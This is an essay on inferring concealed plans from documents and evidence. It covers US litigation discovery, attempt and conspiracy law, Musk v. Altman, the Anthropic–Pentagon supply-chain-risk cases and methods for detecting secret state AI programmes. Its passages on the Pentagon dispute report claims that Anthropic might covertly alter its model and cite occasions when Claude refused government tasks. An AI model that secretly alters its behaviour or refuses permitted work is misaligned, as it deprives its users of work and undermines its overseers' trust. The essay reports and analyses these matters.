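Suppose the AI company with the relocation file accepted a state tax break in return for a promise to stay, then left, and the state sues it for fraud. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's documents on the disputed questions through a process called discovery. The state would ask for every draft of the relocation file, the board's minutes and the finance chief's messages to the foreign landlord. Discovery removes much of the selection effect in a leak, because the company has to produce the dull files as well as the alarming ones. If a complete search found no board paper about a move, that would be strong evidence against a hidden plan.

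The files are selected again at trial, where the state's lawyers will show the jury the worst 20 pages out of perhaps 200,000. The company can respond by showing the jury other pages. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side presents part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

Witnesses also have to answer questions under oath, first in a deposition before the trial and then in front of the jury. Lying under oath is a crime, and the other side's lawyer can confront a witness with documents that contradict the answer. The finance chief would have to say when the board first discussed leaving and who was in the room.

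These powers also apply to people who have left the organisation. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge required Ilya Sutskever, by then running another company, to hand over a memo about his co-founder Greg Brockman. OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before firing Sam Altman in November 2023, according to MLex (2025), a legal news service. The main exception is confidential legal advice. A company can withhold its lawyers' opinion of a lease, but sending them a copy of the lease doesn't let it withhold the lease itself.

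Courts also state in advance how sure they must be. In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. This threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally refuse to express as a number. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold of 91 per cent. On the earlier invented figures, the relocation file and the lease together put the probability of a hidden plan at 81 per cent, which would meet the civil standard but fall short of the threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio.

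### Preparation and attempt

Criminal courts have long had to decide how far a plan must go before the law can punish it. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a clerk they meant to rob of a payroll. The police arrested the men before they found the clerk. New York's highest court overturned Charles Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not come close enough to robbing anyone.

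The Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many American states have followed, has a test that is easier for prosecutors to meet, and Rizzo would probably have lost under it. The defendant must have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime that is "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. The Code's examples include lying in wait, scouting the place and carrying tools that have no lawful use in the circumstances. In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a federal appeals court used this test to uphold the convictions of men who had watched a Brooklyn bank with shotguns, masks and a false number plate in their car, but never started the robbery.

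For a criminal attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school's lavatory block and left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil.

"Strongly corroborative" is close to what a statistician would call a high likelihood ratio, but a conviction for attempt also depends on how far the person got. An acquittal for attempt is therefore poor evidence that there was no plan. In Rizzo's case, nobody seriously doubted what the group wanted to do.

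Moving a company abroad is legal, so suppose instead that the company wants to export chips without the required licence. A memo on smugglers' methods would be preparation at most. Crates of chips labelled as kitchen equipment and waiting at the port would be a substantial step toward the crime.

Prosecutors can act earlier if at least two people were involved. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Many American laws also require one conspirator to have done something to advance the plan, but this can be as minor as paying a deposit. A document that records an agreement can therefore come close to proving conspiracy by itself, while a list of options doesn't show that anyone agreed to carry them out, however extreme they are.

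### When the files are gone

A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, governs what a judge may do if electronic records are lost.

1. The judge asks whether the party should have kept the records because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and whether it lost them by failing to take reasonable steps.
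2. If copies exist elsewhere, the other side gets those and the rule goes no further.
3. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting it tell the jury what happened.
4. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the records may the judge presume that they were unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

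The fourth step is the adverse inference. Some appeals courts used to allow it when a party had only been careless, but the 2015 rule ended that practice for electronic records. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose accidents wipe out a year of messages at 5 per cent of companies, whether or not they have a hidden plan. A loss known to be an accident then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of a plan. Suppose also that 20 per cent of companies with a plan destroy their messages on purpose, compared with 1 per cent of those without. Proof of deliberate destruction would raise the probability of a plan from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. If nobody can tell whether the loss was accidental or deliberate, the probability rises only to about 32 per cent.

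Even deliberate destruction of records doesn't show what was in them. Executives might delete messages to hide an affair or a product failure unrelated to the case.

In the best-known recent example, Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless staff switched the history on, and Google left that choice to employees even after litigation had begun. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of a lawsuit over its app store. That December he told the jury in *Epic v. Google* that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company. Epic won, though it also had plenty of other evidence.

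### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a money-making business. His best evidence was private notes that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept in 2017, the year of the countries plan. The founders were then arguing over whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it.

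Musk's lawyers obtained the notes through discovery, and passages became public in January 2026. In one, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. In another, he thought about how to get free of Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a November 2017 note in which he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Brockman also called converting without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt", according to TBPN Digest's *Elon vs. OpenAI* (2026), and expected Musk to complain, correctly, that the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit.

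Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, considered this substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked the notes. It said that Musk himself had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and that the talks failed because he wanted full control. OpenAI also compared a filing's claim that Musk wanted it to stay "essentially philanthropic" with a longer record of his words, in which he talked about changing it into a company.

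Both accounts could be partly true. Musk may have known all about a for-profit he would lead but nothing about one that would go ahead without him.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January to end the case before trial. She compared the notes with what Altman was telling Musk's side at about the same time, including that he "remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure". *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that she found the notes open to several interpretations, one of which would support fraud. She did not have to choose the most likely interpretation, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. She also found enough evidence for jurors to consider whether Microsoft had known of any wrongdoing.

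The assurances matter more than the notes alone. A person who writes that a statement would be a lie may be planning to lie, or may be explaining to himself why he shouldn't make the statement. What he and his colleagues said next shows which it was. The notes are unusually good evidence of Brockman's state of mind, since he apparently wrote them only for himself, but he could not commit OpenAI on his own. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, more than a year later, so it could have been planned in 2017 or decided afresh after Musk left in 2018.

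Brockman had to answer questions about the notes in a sworn deposition, which Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, expected to be a major problem for the defence. But on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and he had filed in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors never reached whether Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly himself. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

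Nobody ruled on whether there had been a concealed plan. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's founders were honest with Musk, and the judge's January order was not a finding of fraud. The verdict is slight evidence about when Musk could have discovered what OpenAI was doing. Time limits of this kind generally start to run when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm, so the jurors probably thought he could have discovered it by 2021, when OpenAI's profit-making arm was already public. That is little evidence of what he could have known in 2017.

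### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised questions about the intent of both sides. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for weapons that kill without human control or for mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out, while the government argued that Anthropic might sabotage or restrict its own product.

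On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found, mostly from officials' own records, that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

| Record | What Lin drew from it |
|---|---|
| Posts by President Trump and Hegseth, 27 February | They attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology before officials had made the formal findings |
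| A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, 2 March | He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown |
| Emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | The talks were courteous, and on 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote "we are very close here" |
| Sworn account of a meeting on 24 February, by Anthropic's Sarah Heck | Hegseth praised Claude and threatened to call the company either a risk or essential to national security |
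| Clearances and contracts from 2024 and 2025 | The military had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and trusted it while the same usage limits applied |
| Talks from April on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model | Agencies still wanted to work with the supposed saboteur |

Under the two-step test Lin used, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could have. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the records didn't mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

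The email of 4 March is the most revealing item, because an official who feared that a company would sabotage its software would be unlikely to seek a contract with it. The government could reply that by accepting "all lawful uses" the company would have shown it could be trusted, but its lawyers had undermined that reply by stating in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said.

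Sworn evidence also weakened some of the claims. Michael had written in the memo that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a court declaration, he explained that this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. The commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6* recounts that Heck denied under oath that the company had sought an approval role. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. A reader with only the leaked memo could not have known how little evidence supported either claim.

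The government's lawyers also cited an angry internal message by Amodei as a justification, but Hegseth had signed the designation on 3 March, the day before a news site published the message. Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had known of the message when they decided.

### The appeals court's answer

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. They decided that those intentions didn't matter because the law was concerned only with what Anthropic does.

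This depended on the wording of two statutes. The law in Lin's case defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously" introduce unwanted functions. The law in the Washington case also mentions sabotage and malice but adds "otherwise manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that an openly stated licence term can make a supplier a security risk under the majority's reading.

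Once the judges had set intent aside, they needed much less evidence. They relied on the facts that Anthropic trained the model, could supply new versions and openly built restrictions into it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that they also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved the problems. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A refusal of this kind can be evidence of a supplier's capability without being evidence of its intent.

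The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the two rulings are hard to reconcile on the government's motive. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon's fear reasonable. It also deferred to officials on national security more than Lin had, and the more a court defers to an official's stated reason, the less it will learn about whether that reason was the real one.

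Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, especially since Morse chose them because they ended in reversal. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

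### Do "hot documents" prove anything?

Antitrust lawyers call internal papers with incriminating language hot documents. Judge Frank Easterbrook attacked their use in *A.A. Poultry Farms v. Rose Acre Farms* (1989). Competitors of Rose Acre, an Indiana egg producer, accused it of cutting prices to drive them out of business, and they had evidence that its people had said this was the aim. A jury believed the competitors, but the trial judge overruled it, and Easterbrook's court agreed with the judge.

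Easterbrook argued that firms always want to "crush their rivals if they can". Companies that win by selling cheaper eggs and companies that cheat both express greed and glee at a competitor's troubles in their files, so such language has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He also complained that lawyers rummage through a company's records for whatever will sound worst to a jury, the same problem as with the leaker who has 200 files. He preferred to ask whether the alleged scheme could have worked. Predatory pricing pays only if the survivor can later raise prices for long enough to recover its losses, which is very difficult in a market with many egg producers.

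The law professor Marina Lao replied in *Reclaiming a Role for Intent Evidence in Monopolization Analysis* (2004) by distinguishing a general wish to win from a specific purpose of shutting competitors out by means other than a better product. She argued that when outsiders can't tell what a business practice will do, the reasons its designers gave each other can help a court interpret it, because executives usually understand their market better than a judge does.

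Lao is right about documents that explain how a scheme is meant to work. Any ambitious company could write "We will own the market for AI assistants", but few would write a memo proposing to cut off a competitor's access to a model the week before the competitor launches a product, so that the product fails, unless that was their purpose. Easterbrook's test is still a useful check on whether the plan in the memo was feasible.

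Courts often favor the economic evidence when it conflicts with the documents. The US Federal Trade Commission built much of its case against Meta on Mark Zuckerberg's emails, including one from 2008 in which he wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the commission had not shown that the company still had a monopoly, and the emails were not enough to establish the state of the market in 2025.

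Easterbrook's advice to ignore intent doesn't apply to fraud or retaliation. Whether Altman's assurances were lies, or whether Hegseth was punishing speech, depends on what each man was thinking, and a study of prices can't replace the diary or the emails as evidence of that.

### What people write when they expect a lawsuit

Employees write differently when they know a court may read their messages. In 2008, when Google was under antitrust scrutiny, its executives told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects. The company also ran training called "Communicate with Care". The Justice Department accused it of teaching staff to copy lawyers into ordinary business emails so that it could later claim the emails were confidential legal advice. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far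 it went to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no penalty for this because a penalty would not have changed the result.

This caution makes a missing document weaker evidence that there is no plan. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of companies with a hidden plan had a board resolution that outsiders could find, so a search that found none lowered the probability of a plan from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. If lawyers have persuaded most boards not to put such plans in writing and the 30 per cent drops to 5 per cent, finding no resolution leaves the probability at almost 10 per cent.

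The prospect of a lawsuit also leads people to write documents that are too reassuring or too convenient. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use its engineer's account of a level-crossing accident as an ordinary business record. The Supreme Court refused to allow this because the railway kept such reports mainly for litigation, not for running trains. Michael's memo deserves some of the same suspicion, since he wrote it three days after Hegseth publicly announced the decision it was supposed to justify. An outsider should therefore compare a document's date with the date of the decision and the date when its author could first have expected to be sued.

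People tend to be less careful when they think they are writing in private. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that legal privilege did not shield a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot about his own case from prosecutors. Employees who share their thinking with a chatbot may now be leaving records as candid as Brockman's notes, though this may change if their lawyers warn them to stop.

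## How can one state tell whether another has a secret AI programme?

A government that suspects a rival of building advanced AI in secret has to work from published papers, satellite images, trade records and the few people willing to talk. A court can force a company to open its archive and its executives to testify under oath, but no court can force the Chinese or American government to do the same. American analysts argue most about China, whose officials publish a great deal about AI in general but very little about military projects.

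People in this debate often confuse the claim that China's leaders want artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the claim that they have a hidden programme to get it. The leaders could want AGI, and say so in a published government plan, without having a hidden programme.

### Which Chinese documents carry weight

The authority of a Chinese document depends mainly on who issued it. The Communist Party sets the direction, the State Council (the cabinet) turns it into plans, and ministries and local governments carry them out. The most authoritative documents are often the vaguest, because names, dates and sums of money tend to appear in documents issued at lower levels.

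| Document | Who issues it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision or Politburo summary | The Party's top leaders | What officials must treat as a priority | Which projects, and how much money |
| Five-year plan | The government, following Party proposals | Priorities across the whole state | How seriously to take any one phrase |
| State Council plan or opinion | The cabinet | Goals and target years | Whether ministries meet them |
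| Ministry or local notice | A ministry, province or city | Who should do what, and who gets subsidies | Whether national leaders share the ambition |
| Military procurement notice | A unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) | That a unit wanted to buy something | Whether it works, and what the army buys in secret |
| Patent application | A company or institute | That somebody designed something | Whether anybody built it |
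| Academic article | Individual researchers | What specialists are discussing | Official policy |

A document from the bottom half of this table can be more useful for finding a secret programme than one from the top. A notice that a missile unit had bought 20,000 AI chips would be better evidence than a Politburo sentence about the importance of AI, because the notice would record spending. But the state chose to publish all of these documents, so a programme it wanted to hide would appear in them only by mistake.

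*Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, shows how much an outsider can learn from such sources. Haver looked for signs that the PLA was using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, for intelligence work. The sample was military newspaper articles, papers by PLA researchers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onwards.

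One of the academic papers, from June 2024, was by military and civilian researchers who had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse public information. In a patent application that December, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on informants' reports, intercepted signals and satellite data. Haver judged from the procurement records that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence purposes. A contractor also claimed to have supplied the PLA with a tool based on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

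Haver warns that these sources don't necessarily represent official policy and that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The study is good evidence that parts of the PLA want such tools and have probably started buying them. It is very weak evidence of a secret AGI programme, since an army without one would buy chatbots too, as the Pentagon has done for more than a million of its people. Some of the papers may also be deliberately misleading. PLA researchers worry that foreign agencies will use AI to forge technical documents to deceive them, and Haver points out that Chinese agencies could do the same to Western readers.

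Counting ties to the military has a similar weakness. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented links to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of research. A share of about one in ten is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, so a similar count for American data centres would include many companies with military links.

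### Do China's leaders want AGI?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the fullest case that China's government is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It traces the goal through eight years of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed general AI models and theory among its research subjects. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020 and promised in its 2023 measures to explore new paths to AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

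Sceptics doubt that China's leaders share this goal. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), a newsletter article, grants that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, but finds that policymakers don't seem focused on racing to build it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race to AGI misleading and argues that China puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms rushing to build robotaxis, delivery drones and humanoid robots in large numbers, which fits that view.

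The Jamestown article is most convincing about the cities, whose documents use the term "AGI" and attach institutes and subsidies to it. It is less convincing about the national leadership. For instance, it argues that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi never used the term. If a speech counts as evidence whether or not it mentions AGI, it can't help distinguish leaders who seek AGI from leaders who don't. The article also treats a ministry's instruction to develop "general large models" as part of the AGI agenda, but a ministry that only wanted tools like ChatGPT for use in factories would have written the same thing.

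The believers have better evidence in a Politburo statement from the spring of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an invented debate between a believer and a sceptic, quotes the Politburo as stressing the "development of artificial general intelligence". The sceptic replies that an earlier AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million, and that the state spread the money over dozens of small research projects instead of building one giant computing cluster.

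The newest evidence is China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the plan a central document guiding Chinese policy through 2030, so a commitment to AGI there would matter. The LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reported that it contained one. The passage is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and readers disagreed about the translation. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or AI with many uses.

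Suppose the phrase would appear in 80 per cent of cases where leaders were aiming at human-level AI, and in 50 per cent of cases where they wanted versatile software. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1.6, which would raise a reader's estimate that leaders were aiming at human-level AI from 30 per cent to 41 per cent. The phrase is therefore weak evidence, even though it comes from the highest level of government.

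On the evidence so far, the Chinese state pays for AGI research and some cities pursue AGI by name, but nothing published shows that national leaders think it is near or have ordered a race for it. Company leaders' statements can't settle what national leaders think, and they conflict. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty, while Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has said he doesn't think about it much. A national budget for one enormous training cluster, with a named director, would be much stronger evidence of a state-ordered race than slogans are.

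### How American plans look from Beijing

Chinese analysts face an equally confusing set of American papers. In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, says that the United States already led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses how a national project might work and warns that existing supply chains could let the Chinese Communist Party plant "trojan horses" in the project's data centres. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, with an order that compared its urgency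 and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

Beijing doesn't publish its intelligence estimates of American AI, so outsiders rely mostly on speeches. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it. This diplomatic position would suit China whether its leaders feared an American AGI project or only resented American controls on chip exports. Haver's sources show that PLA researchers study how the American military uses AI, probably in part to copy it, but this is also weak evidence of how their superiors interpret the calls for an AGI project.

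A careful analyst in Beijing would rank the American papers by authority too. The commission can make recommendations but can't spend money or give orders, so its proposal belongs near the bottom. The Genesis order has a president's authority, but it concerns scientific research. Someone used to a system in which official bodies rarely publish ideas their leaders dislike could easily give the commission more weight than Congress does. Americans who read a Shanghai city notice as Xi's own plan make a similar error. The comparison to the Manhattan Project also causes confusion, because an American senator may take it to mean a large budget while a foreign general takes it to mean a secret weapon.

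Misreadings could be dangerous if states start to threaten each other's AI projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries slow AI progress by threatening to sabotage any rival that pulls ahead. They doubt that this arrangement would remain stable unless each side could see the other's projects clearly. A state that mistook an ordinary data centre for an AGI project might attack it, and one that trusted a false denial might not act in time. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI and has therefore put unusual effort into studying how one government could check on another.

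### Buildings, electricity and chips

Suspicion of a secret AI programme often starts with a building. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the Atlantic Council fellow Joe Webster suggests that a huge military command complex near the Chinese capital may hide a data centre for AGI. Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence.

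That last remark is true but can't support the suspicion, because finding nothing lowers the probability of a secret data centre. The drop is large if one would be hard to hide and small if it would be easy.

How hard an AI facility is to hide depends on its size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what would give away facilities of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 needs roughly a kilowatt in a data centre.

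| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on something like a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

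Cooling equipment is the main clue to a hidden data centre because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A facility with 10,000 chips could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower on a building that small would be unusual in the United States, where only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity bills don't reveal small sites either, since millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

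Researchers without secret sources have already found many of the big sites. Epoch AI, a research group, combines satellite images with building permits and company papers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that massive chillers are hard to hide. The resulting size estimates are rough. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the real cooling capacity may be twice or half what Epoch's model estimates from the number of fans. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had looked only for the largest facilities and had located ones holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They also report that it had traced 15.7 million chips to an owner.

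A state that tries to hide its chips can conceal larger sites than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites comes from one open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may find smaller ones. A simpler way to hide a programme is to run it inside a known data centre. Satellite images can show how many chillers are on an Alibaba building, but not whether the chips inside are answering shoppers' questions or training a model for the army.

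Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret buildings as a backup, partly because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors could question the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. Like nuclear inspectors, they could also compare buildings with their blueprints to look for hidden rooms.

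Chips entering China are already hard to trace. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces and cited interviews with sellers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) cites a Reuters report that someone, probably American agencies, had hidden trackers in server packaging to see whether the servers ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

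Most chip smuggling into China is probably commercial. Chinese companies want the chips for the same reasons American ones do, so large-scale smuggling would occur with or without a secret state programme. A purchase would be stronger evidence of such a programme if the buyer had no visible product, paid more than the market price and sent all the chips to a site with its own power station.

### People who stop publishing and people who talk

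Tracking another state's chips reveals little about its early research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes far more chips, so a secret programme would become easier to detect as it approached a result.

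There are fewer frontier AI researchers than small computing clusters. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to follow many of them by name. A halt in publication can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a prototype of a more systematic approach, a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and research that analysts can monitor for warning signs.

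Silence was a better clue to a secret project in 1942 than it is now, because physicists then had few other reasons to stop publishing. AI researchers also stop when they join a company that guards its methods. Suppose 1,000 leading Chinese researchers publish regularly and 5 per cent of them stop each year for ordinary reasons. If a secret project recruited 30 of them, about 80 would stop instead of 50, and a careful analyst would notice. But if companies became more secretive and the ordinary rate rose to 10 per cent, 100 would stop with no project at all. It would help to know whether the researchers who stopped publishing shared a speciality, moved to the same city or no longer went to conferences abroad.

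Job advertisements are even less useful, since a secret project can recruit by approaching people directly. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, in which case tracking researchers' careers would reveal less.

Informants can reveal things that satellites can't, including what a state's leaders have decided. Scher's catalogue of 28 verification methods puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. It proposes anonymous channels, asylum for a whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty also allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no country has ever asked for one. Scher includes lie detectors only as an extra layer, because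 scientists haven't shown that the devices screen people reliably. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding the world with disinformation.

The chance that an informant will reveal a secret programme depends on how likely each member of staff is to talk. If each of a project's 500 staff had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, somebody would almost certainly do so that year. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the probability of a leak would fall to 39 per cent a year. The Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests that the rate can be far lower. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty. Western governments had suspicions but little inside knowledge until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, some 15 years after the programme's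 main organisation began work. But Soviet scientists could seldom leave the country, whereas many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked abroad.

### Published odds of getting caught

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which China and the United States put their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to the central estimate, quoted in a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80 per cent interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents,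 before accounting for the chance that the project is discovered later.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It adds that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, with about 99 per cent of chips in large data centres that governments could declare, but they are summarising the same plan, so theirs isn't an independent estimate.

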